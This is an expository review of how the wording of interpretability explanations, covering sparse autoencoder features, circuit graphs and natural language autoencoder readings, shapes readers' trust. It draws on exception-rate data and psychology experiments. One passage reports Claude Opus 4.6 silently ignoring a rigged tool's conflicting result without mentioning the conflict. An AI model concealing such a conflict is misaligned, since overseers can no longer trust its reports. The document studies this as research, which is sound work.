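# How the form of an explanation affects readers' trust in interpretability accounts of AI models

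## What is being asked about explanations and trust

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of computation to produce the next word. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but it is harder to know what they represent, and much of interpretability involves trying to explain this in ordinary words. Readers often see the result as a short general sentence, such as "this feature responds to harmful requests".

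Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, list safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as possible uses for such sentences, and they worry that people will adopt explanations that are intuitive and appealing but wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research teams gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of how the same model carries out an algorithmic task.

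A narrower suspicion is that readers may trust simple statements about models more than they should, because the statements are simple and mention no exceptions. This concerns an explanation's form (its length, generality and wording, and whether it mentions exceptions), which is separate from whether it is true.

### Features, circuits and prose readings

The most common kind of interpretability account is a feature with a written description. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for a concept. Single neurons make poor units of explanation because most of them take part in many unrelated functions, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features out of many. To identify a feature's concept, they collect texts on which the feature activates and look for what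 the texts share. Often a language model finds the shared element and writes the description, and a second one tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will activate.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Narrow features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, feed into general ones that activate on many kinds of harmful request. The researchers warn that their short labels for the features are very rough and leave out a lot of detail.

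Lindsey and colleagues also traced circuits, which are accounts of how features act on one another as the model reaches an answer. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". The researchers swapped part of the model for a more readable substitute, computed which features influenced which, dropped the weak links and grouped the rest by hand. This left a graph with a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named the capitals of other states. The graph also contains "error nodes", which stand for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis about Claude.

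The newest kind of account is the prose reading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write a passage of English about a single list of activations, and another to recover the list from the passage alone. Training rewards the two models for how closely the recovered list matches the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, written for general readers, explains that this indirect method is used because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the English against it directly.

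### Counting exceptions on one example

In a hypothetical example, a team describes a feature as responding to harmful requests and tests it on 1,000 inputs, 100 of which are harmful requests.

| | Feature activates | Feature stays inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 60 | 40 |
| Other inputs | 20 | 880 |

The scope of an explanation is the set of cases its wording covers, which in the example is all 100 harmful requests. An exception is a case within the scope in which the model does not behave as described, and the team has found 40 of them. Recall is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature, which is 60% here. The exception rate is one minus recall, or 40%. Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, which is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

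The 20 other inputs, which might be crime reports or questions about rat poison, lower precision. Strictly, they are not exceptions to the sentence, because it is only about harmful requests. But they count as errors under the stricter reading that Huang and colleagues adopt, in which a description is correct only if the neuron activates on every input the description covers and no others.

Either way, someone has to decide what an explanation covers before anyone can count. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether the description of a neuron as activating on "years between 2000 and 2003" included 2000 and 2003. They decided that it did, and remarked that "the explanations often need their own explanations". The scope is harder to settle for a word like "harmful", which is much vaguer than "between".

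Sensitivity is a related measure that does not require a written description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect 15 texts that activate a feature, have a language model write ten similar texts, and measure the share of the new texts that also activate it. A feature can have high sensitivity but low recall. If a feature described as "harmful requests" activates on nearly every request about weapons but on none about fraud, its recall is low. Its sensitivity is still high, because new texts modelled on its activating examples will all be about weapons, and nearly all of them will activate it. A narrower description would fix the low recall. Low sensitivity is a more serious problem, because the feature stays inactive on texts that closely resemble the ones it activates on, and it is hard to see how rewording the description would help.

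Some papers swap the terms "precision" and "recall". Huang and colleagues treat the description as a predictor of the neuron, so their "precision" is the share of described inputs on which the neuron activates, which is recall as defined above. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the terms the same way. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) treats the neuron as a detector of the concept, which gives the definitions above. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "precision" in a different sense, for how sharply an explanation narrows down what one should expect to observe.

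The team could now report that the feature activates on all harmful requests. This would be an exceptionless pattern, meaning a regularity stated as holding in every case in its scope. Or it could report that the feature activated on 60 of 100 harmful requests and missed those about fraud. This would be a rule with exceptions, meaning a regularity stated together with the cases in which it fails. The exceptionless form has some prestige. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an appeal to general laws among the virtues of an explanation, and they characterise such laws as "for all" statements that are true and not true by accident.

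In practice the team will probably write "this feature responds to harmful requests", without "all" or "60 of 100". This is a generic statement, a general claim with no quantifier. Another example is "ducks lay eggs", which people accept even though male ducks don't lay eggs. So it is not obvious how strong a claim readers will think the team is making.

### Cases with no explanation at all

Exceptions are known failures of an explanation. A method can also fail to give a usable explanation, and its coverage is the share of all cases studied for which it gives one. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. Sparse autoencoder features can also have what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "unpredictable coverage gaps".

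Low coverage and a high exception rate are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Suppose the team tries to trace why the model refuses 200 harmful requests and gets a readable circuit for 50. In all 50, the harmful-request feature drives the refusal. The sentence "the model refuses because this feature activates" then has no known exception, but nobody knows why the model refuses in the other 150 cases. Further testing of the 50 circuits would not explain those cases.

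### Trust in what, and how much

Writers on trust in AI have found that they need to specify what is being trusted. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) distinguishes trust in one decision, in a type of system, and in AI in general. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) similarly distinguishes trust in the whole model from trust in its individual predictions. Interpretability calls for a slightly different division because the reader receives an explanation. She may trust the explanation, the method that produced it, or the model it explains.

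Trust in the explanation and trust in the model can even move in opposite directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The prose readings suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. A reader who finds this convincing should trust the explanation more and, if anything, trust the model's reports less.

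Readers can also have excellent reason to think that a method does what it was trained to do, but little reason to believe a particular sentence in one of its explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score their method by how much of the variation in the activations the second network recovers from the English, which is 0.6 to 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares vectors, not claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev with a similar system, in which the written descriptions retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to confirm mostly that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good".

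How much trust is too much? A trust score cannot answer this alone. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes trust, a state of the user, from trustworthiness, which consists of properties of the system such as competence and reliability. Calibration is the match between the two, an idea that *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) traces to Lee and See. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring trust while people use an AI system, turns the idea into a subtraction:

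Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust in the system, M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, and Δ is H − M. The person over-trusts the system if Δ is above a chosen threshold and under-trusts it if Δ is below minus that threshold. Anything in between counts as well-calibrated trust. The threshold should be lower where mistakes are more serious.

The same subtraction works for explanations. If a reader sees the sentence about harmful requests and says the feature is 95% likely to activate on a new harmful request, but recall is 60%, the gap is 35 points. Her trust is calibrated when her confidence in explanations matches how often they are right, so that about nine in ten of those she is 90% confident in are correct. To measure her trust in the method, a researcher would ask her what share of its explanations will pass a test, then run the test. To measure her trust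 in the model, the researcher would compare how often she accepts its output with how often the output is correct.

Readers overrate an explanation when they are more confident in it than its accuracy and evidence warrant. A reader who is certain of an explanation after seeing three examples overrates it even if it is true. Measuring this kind of overrating requires a benchmark besides accuracy, such as the confidence that sound statistical inference from the same examples would support.

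### The suspicion as an argument

With these terms the suspicion can be set out in steps.

1. Many explanations of model internals have exceptions.
2. Reports often state them in a form that shows none.
3. Readers judge that form better than the evidence warrants.
4. The judgement carries over into trust.

Therefore, readers overrate these explanations.

Tests can show whether an explanation has exceptions only if they include inputs on which the feature might stay inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of six animals: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates only on the dogs and the cat, and someone describes it as an "animal" unit. A rater who sees only those three pictures will give the description full marks because they all show animals, but the description is wrong for the other three. Checking only activating examples is a common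 way to evaluate descriptions, but it cannot establish the exception rate.

Testing the claim about reports requires someone to read a fair sample of them and count how many state exceptions. The claim also has to hold for explanations that have exceptions. If researchers stated exceptions whenever there were any, the first two premises could both be true without any reader being misled. The count must also record where each caveat appears. Lindsey and colleagues set out their limitations near the beginning of a very long paper, and a study would need to check whether readers who see one diagram from it also see those limitations.

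Testing premise 3 requires experiments in which readers see the same finding in different forms. A version that lists exceptions also gives its readers more information, so they ought to be less confident, and a difference between the two groups does not by itself show that either is mistaken. The experimenter has to compare each group's confidence with what the evidence supports. The premise may also well be false. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of research on how people explain things to one another, concludes that people rarely if ever expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. Readers may take "responds to harmful requests" the way they take "ducks lay eggs", already allowing for exceptions that nobody mentioned. Psychologists have studied the appeal of exceptionless patterns directly, though mostly not with explanations of AI models.

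People can call an explanation good without believing it, and this step from judgement to trust is easy to overlook. Miller's review also finds that the most likely explanation is not always the one people think is best. A high rating for clarity or satisfaction therefore does not establish premise 4. The evidence has to show that readers' confidence or behaviour changes, and whether the change concerns the explanation, the method or the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, divides measures of trust into self-reported and observed ones, and notes that some studies only ask people to rate a single statement such as "I trust the system's recommendation". Observing whether a reader skips a check she would otherwise have made would be better evidence for premise 4. Results from members of the public may not apply to an engineer who works with sparse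 autoencoders every day, because she may discount a feature label without thinking about it.

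## How often explanations of model internals have exceptions

The argument's first premise is that many explanations of model internals have exceptions. Reading feature descriptions for mistakes is not enough to test this premise, because the descriptions are usually written in a way that hides exceptions.

### From activating examples to a description

To describe a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and record how strongly the feature activates on each token, which is a word or part of a word. They keep passages on which it activates, mostly those with the strongest activations. Tian and colleagues, for example, searched two million tokens and kept 15 short excerpts per feature: the ten with the strongest activations, and five more drawn with a preference for strong activations. A person or a language model then reads the excerpts and writes down what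 they share. If all 15 ask for help with a crime, the description will be something like "harmful requests".

That description fits the excerpts equally well whether the feature activates on every harmful request in the two million tokens or on one in fifty. In the second case, the other 49 requests never reach the person writing the description. Collecting more excerpts does not help, because the new ones will be activating passages too. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, a researcher would see only the 80 that activated the feature. That is enough to work out precision but not recall, which also depends on the 40 harmful requests she never sees. (The excerpts do carry some indirect evidence about breadth, since a feature for every kind of harmful request would probably have produced a more varied set.)

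The automated check described earlier, in which a second language model predicts activations from the description, gives each feature an interpretability score. This check can easily overlook exceptions when the concept is rare. If one passage in 10,000 is a harmful request, 100 random passages will probably contain none, so a feature that fails to activate on most harmful requests can still score very well.

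Huang and colleagues applied their stricter reading to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the described concept influenced the model's output through them. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect. Single neurons are poor units of explanation, though, so sparse autoencoder features ought to do better.

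### The sensitivity of well-described features

In a test like Huang's, a miss can mean that the description is poor or that the unit is unreliable. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity measure isolates the second problem because it uses no description. It is the share of ten new texts, modelled on a feature's examples, that activate the feature.

Their most detailed results come from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. Each had to activate at least 15 times in two million tokens and keep activating on at least 90% of its excerpts after the researchers shortened them to a few words on either side. Without the second filter, a feature that depends on a long context would have failed on short new texts simply because they lacked that context.

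Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability. Among these well-described features, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they stayed inactive on at least half of the texts written to resemble their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The other 94% of well-described features activated on more than half of such texts, and high sensitivity scores were common.

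Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but a low score is still informative. If we treat the ten texts as independent, a feature that really activates on 90% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less only about once in 600 tries, so very few of the 82 can be features that good. A perfect score is weaker evidence, because a feature that misses a quarter of similar texts would still activate on all ten about 6% of the time.

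The generated texts that failed to activate a feature seem to be real exceptions to its explanation, rather than bad texts from the language model. Human annotators compared 102 texts with features' real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of a set of genuine activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 unrelated. They also rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as unrelated or only weakly related. At least one annotator was an author of the study, but the blinding makes this less of a worry.

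These figures probably understate how often published descriptions have exceptions. The filters removed four-fifths of the sample, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may over-represent common and simple features. A feature for some rare danger could easily activate fewer than 15 times in two million tokens of ordinary text.

Sensitivity is also a generous standard because it does not account for imprecision in the written description. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automatically written descriptions to the language model's instructions, and the texts it generated activated the features less often. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise. A feature's recall, measured against its written label, will therefore often be lower than its sensitivity.

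Sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the average share of missed texts roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with size in a set of smaller autoencoders trained on two models. That set covered seven designs, including one meant to fix problems that come with size. Yet larger autoencoders tend to do better on the usual measures, which are how accurately they reproduce the model's activity and how easy their features are to describe. A researcher who relied on those measures would choose the larger autoencoder and might not notice that its features miss more texts.

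### Feature absorption

One kind of miss has a known cause, which Chanin and colleagues (2024, cited by Tian and colleagues) called feature absorption. It occurs when one concept falls entirely within another. For example, suppose an autoencoder has a general feature for words that start with S and a narrow feature for the word "short". One would expect both to activate on "short".

Write *s* for the direction in which the model represents "starts with S", and *w* for everything else it represents about the word "short". The model's activation on that word is then *s* + *w*. With one feature for *s* and another for *w*, the autoencoder needs two active features to rewrite it. But it can also change the narrow feature's direction to *s* + *w* and leave the general feature switched off:

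1·*s* + 1·*w* = 0·*s* + 1·(*s* + *w*)

Both sides reproduce the activation exactly, but the right-hand side uses one active feature instead of two. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few active features, so training favours the right-hand side. The general feature then activates on "sun" and "silver" but not on "short". Someone who reads its strongest examples will see a list of words starting with S and will naturally describe it as the feature for such words.

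Absorption causes exceptions in cases specific enough to have a feature of their own. If the same thing happened to a general feature for harmful requests, it might stay inactive on requests about hacking because a narrower hacking feature activated instead. This example is conjecture, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the general feature to flag harmful requests.

Exceptions are easier to state when they have an orderly cause. For example, "words that start with S, except 'short' and a few others with their own features" is a good rule with exceptions. Many of the misses that Tian and colleagues found may have no such simple description.

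### Patterns that change with the dataset

A description can also be wrong because the unit activates on inputs that the description doesn't cover. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. Those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have reached a simple description that failed on the other two.

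To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary combination of neurons with no particular reason to represent anything. The rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

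| Sentences in the set | Units or sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The samples are small, but the random directions did about as well as the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to BERT representing similar sentences with similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, which is why the pattern changes from one dataset to the next. The neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The researchers also list annotator error as a contributing cause.

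A Wikipedia sentence that activates neuron 221 lowers the precision of the explanation "this neuron responds to questions about songs", but it isn't an exception to it. The same was true of the crime reports in the earlier example. The sentence would still mislead anyone who took the neuron's activity as a sign that the text was about a song.

BERT is old, and researchers now mostly describe learned features instead of single neurons, but the difficulty remains. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cites an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations. Trained features may still be meaningful, but a good score is poor evidence that a feature matches something the model uses. Shi and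 colleagues also point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Explanations of how a model carries out a task can also have exceptions, because researchers often simplify the model before they try to interpret it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones.

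The researchers first trained small two-layer models on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The models became almost perfect on unseen arrangements of brackets and reached about 75% accuracy on deeper nesting. The researchers then simplified the component that picks out the opening bracket by keeping only the few dimensions along which its internal vectors varied most.

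With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. Anyone who had inferred the algorithm from the simplified model would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail on some of these arrangements.

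A different simplification forced the component to attend to a single earlier bracket. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An explanation based on it would overstate the original model's ability, which is a worse mistake than understating it if the purpose is to anticipate failures.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified these models one attention head (a component that draws information from earlier text) at a time. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was worst for a head involved in repeating names from earlier in the code. With that head simplified, the two versions agreed on 75% of predictions of repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in one of the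 other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so the problem does not arise with every kind of new input.

These were small models, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The results show that an explanation can hold on every familiar input and fail on new ones, but they don't measure how often this happens with the circuits that researchers publish about large models. Later work has tested prediction in new situations more directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues of several techniques that read a model's activations. None was better than reading the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

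### False claims in prose readings

Natural language autoencoders, the source of the prose readings introduced earlier, were among the techniques in that comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published the method in May 2026, build its two language models from copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer writes the text, and receives the activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt. The reconstructor turns the text back into numbers. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the text written about it and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

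‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

This quantity doesn't measure whether *z* is true. A false sentence doesn't harm the reconstruction if the reconstructor ignores it, and it can even help if it leads the reconstructor to roughly the right numbers.

Because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

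To look for false claims, Anthropic ran the finished system on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model pick out and judge the claims it could check against that text. The system's readings contained false claims at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, the reading of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and even the false ones usually had some connection with the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the readings of several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore advises reading the prose for its themes and confirming findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

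Figures from outside Anthropic are much worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic's researchers had released for open models. A language model split each reading into separate claims and checked them against the source text. Depending on the autoencoder, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading correctly says that the text is about somebody's real name, but gives three invented names.

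These percentages include claims that the source text neither supports nor contradicts, so they are not the share of claims that are false. A claim about what the model expects next, for example, might be one of these and still be correct. The readings were useful despite their errors. A language model given only a reading and ten possible continuations of the text picked the true one at least 96% of the time.

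Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders of their own using the same method, and the problem grew worse with training. In Claude the rate stayed flat, but the models and measures were different, so both results may be right. Neither result gives reason to expect that more training of the same kind will remove the false claims.

A likely reason is that the reconstructor relies mostly on the gist. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined one of the released verbalizers and found that as few as about 2% of its specific claims affected the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a consistent result. When a reconstructor compared a reading of an activation with readings from other conversations, it picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same reading with one claim falsified, it picked the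 original only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, about one and a half standard errors above chance. The experiment treats the original reading as true, although such readings contain many errors. On the other hand, the reconstructor could check its answers against the real activation, which no human reader can do.

All of these tests concern claims about the input text, because those can be checked against the text itself. The claims that matter most for safety are about the model's own processing, for which the evidence is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with a reading that suggested Claude was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed its references to rabbits into references to mice, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activity. In about half of the attempts, the couplet ended with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.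 So in this case the reading had picked up something that influenced the output, but other claims about the model's processing may not be equally reliable.

Training can remove false claims, up to a point. Bazzani and Mossing gave their autoencoders a short extra phase of training in which a language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. But when they did this throughout training, the prose became vague and full of hedges.

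Vagueness is an easy way to avoid being wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* expresses this with a measure of how informative an account *c* is:

*I*(*c*) = −log *μ*(*c*)

Here *μ*(*c*) is the share of all activations for which the account is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so *μ* is 1 and the informativeness is zero. A low rate of false claims is therefore weak evidence of a prose reading's quality unless one also knows how informative its claims are. A vaguer feature description, by contrast, can have more exceptions because it covers more inputs. For example, a feature that activates on most harmful requests will fail to activate on a much larger share of requests in general.

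### How far the first premise holds

Whether many explanations have exceptions depends on how large the exceptions must be. If a single missed case is enough, many explanations of sparse autoencoder features almost certainly have exceptions. Features in the Google autoencoders missed an average of 6% to 15% of closely similar texts, and their written labels would probably do worse. If an explanation must fail in at least half of its cases, the best available figure is 82 out of 1,347 features, or about 6%, which is hard to call "many".

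That figure measures sensitivity, and it comes from one autoencoder for a small model. A better test of the premise would measure recall for each published description of features in large commercial models, as worded. There is no comparable rate for circuits, because the share of prompts for which researchers obtain a readable graph measures coverage. Prose readings need a different version of the premise, because each reading describes a single activation and is either right or wrong about it. The rule that tends to fail is that the claims in a reading are true. It fails often for details of the input text and less often for themes, and nobody has a reliable rate for claims about the model's own processing.

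A short description can have a modest rate of exceptions without being misleading. "Responds to harmful requests" describes a feature that activates on nine in ten harmful requests at least as well as "lay eggs" describes ducks. Exceptions become a problem for the one in sixteen well-described features that fail to activate on half or more of the inputs that fit their descriptions, because those descriptions look just like the others. All 82 of these features had excellent interpretability scores, and across the whole sample the correlation between that score and sensitivity was only 0.24. The description and a high score therefore give a reader very little help in identifying these features.

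## Why people prefer patterns without exceptions

Premise 3 is that readers judge an explanation more favourably than the evidence warrants when it is worded without exceptions. This seems likely if, as one psychological theory holds, explaining something means fitting it under a broad pattern. An exception would then make the pattern a worse explanation, even if the pattern stayed almost as useful in practice.

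### Explaining as fitting a case under a pattern

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, call this theory the subsumptive constraints account. To subsume a case is to show that it is an instance of a general pattern. If Bob caught a cold from someone, his cold is an instance of the pattern in which germs pass between people and make them ill. The "constraints" apply to the person explaining. Only a pattern can answer "why?", so a person who asks that question will look for patterns when she might otherwise have memorised details.

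The idea comes from unification theories in the philosophy of science, associated with Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (1981). According to these theories, an explanation is valuable because it brings many different observations under one pattern. The pattern about germs, for example, covers Bob's cold and many other facts about how diseases spread. Williams and Lombrozo acknowledge that rival theories emphasise logical, probabilistic or causal relations instead. But the psychological account can be right even if unification theories are wrong about explanation, as long as people explain things as if those theories were right.

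Williams and Lombrozo (2013), in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, write that the account implies an explanation should be better if its pattern covers many cases and has few exceptions. They define "scope" as the number of cases to which a pattern successfully applies, so cases that its wording covers but that violate the pattern don't count.

People have to estimate how well a pattern will hold in cases they haven't seen, and they do so partly from what they already know. In the 2013 experiments, people who explained were most likely to find a pattern when the labels on the objects made it seem sensible. For example, the labels "indoor robots" and "outdoor robots" suggest a reason for flat or pointy feet. A familiar description of a feature, such as "harmful requests", might have a similar advantage over a less familiar but more accurate one, though this is conjecture.

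Explaining could also affect learning in other ways. It takes effort, so it might make people pay more attention and learn everything better. It might also entrench a person's first idea, since explaining why a hypothesis is true tends to increase belief in it. The experiments below were partly an attempt to tell these possibilities apart.

### A rule for six robots and a rule for all eight

In 2010, Williams and Lombrozo showed people eight robots from an imaginary planet, four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly. The researchers called this the 75% rule. There was also a 100% rule, which was harder to spot. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' were flat.

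In each of three experiments, one group explained why robots might belong to one of two types, glorps or drents, while a comparison group studied the robots in some other way. Both groups then sorted new robots and said what distinguished the two types.

| Experiment | Task while studying | People | Reported the 100% rule | Reported the 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain | 75 | 35% | 19% |
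| 1 | Describe | 75 | 8% | 53% |
| 2 | Explain | 120 | 40% | 24% |
| 2 | Think aloud | 120 | 13% | 33% |
| 3 | Explain | 60 | 28% | 15% |
| 3 | Study freely | 60 | 13% | 32% |

In total, 91 of 255 explainers found the 100% rule, compared with 30 of 255 people in the other groups. Attention is unlikely to account for the difference, because in the first experiment, people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, and later remembered the robots that fitted the 75% rule better. But they tended to name each foot's shape and miss what the feet had in common. Explaining didn't help people find more rules overall. In the same experiment, 40 explainers and 46 describers reported one of the two rules.

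These results support the subsumptive constraints account, but they are not evidence for premise 3. The 100% rule fit all eight robots, so people who preferred it were not making a mistake. People overrate an exceptionless pattern only if they favour it more strongly than the data justify.

One result suggests that explaining did not make people overconfident. In their third experiment, Williams and Lombrozo asked participants how likely it was that a single feature could classify every robot. Explainers answered 38% on average and the others 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although explainers found an exceptionless rule more often, they were no more likely to believe that one existed.

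### Holding on to a pattern that fails

To test whether searching for broad patterns can lead people into error, researchers need a pattern that has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder reported two such experiments in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013).

In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, "Dax" and "Kez". The description of each vehicle included a colour that no other vehicle had, a feature that suggested a hot or cold climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris", and three irrelevant details. The climate pattern sorted all ten vehicles correctly for half the participants but had two exceptions for the other half. Both groups could sort every vehicle correctly by memorising the colours.

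Participants guessed a vehicle's category, saw the right answer, and then had seven seconds to explain it aloud or, in the other group, to say whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten vehicles correctly in one pass or had gone through the set 15 times. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never achieved a perfect pass, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Without exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

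Later tests indicated that the explainers had gone wrong because they had learned the climate features better than the other group but the colours less well. If a new vehicle had a Dax colour and a Kez climate feature, they were more likely to classify it by climate.

This time the explainers did make a mistake. Feedback had shown them that the pattern failed, and they could have answered correctly every time by using the colours. But the researchers kept swapping climate features at random, which changed the two exceptions from one pass to the next. No one could learn a stable rule with exceptions, and the only reliable alternative to the pattern was a list of ten colours. Interpretability researchers can usually at least record an exception, because a feature that stays inactive on a text will stay inactive when they run the same text again.

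In the second experiment, which used exceptions that stayed the same, 164 people had to learn whether each of ten individuals donated to charity rarely or frequently. Donations followed patterns based on age and personality. For instance, younger people and extraverts rarely donated. Participants could also use names and photographs to learn about each individual separately. For half the participants, each of the two patterns had two exceptions.

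A request to explain might itself suggest that there is a pattern to find, so Williams and colleagues told the comparison group that they would have to explain the individuals' behaviour later. Explaining made no significant difference to errors when the patterns were reliable, but it increased errors by about half a standard deviation when the patterns had exceptions. The explainers did significantly worse on the individuals who broke the patterns, and still did worse on them in the fifth and final pass.

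*Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, a 2011 conference paper by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, reports an earlier version of the experiment with weaker results. That version tested 188 people with a single personality pattern that held for eight of the ten individuals. In the first two passes, the explainers made more errors on the two exceptions, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The difference shrank with further practice, and the tests after learning showed no significant effect of explaining.

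Williams and colleagues suggest that repeated feedback had corrected the explainers, and that misleading generalisations may last longer outside the laboratory, where feedback is less available. This worry is reasonable for feature descriptions too, since a reader may never find out that a feature stayed inactive when it should have activated. The word "illusory" in the paper's title is too strong for the pattern it studied, which was right 80% of the time. The paper also raises the possibility that explaining contributes to conspiracy theories and stereotypes, but every condition in the experiment had a pattern, so it can't show how readily people invent one.

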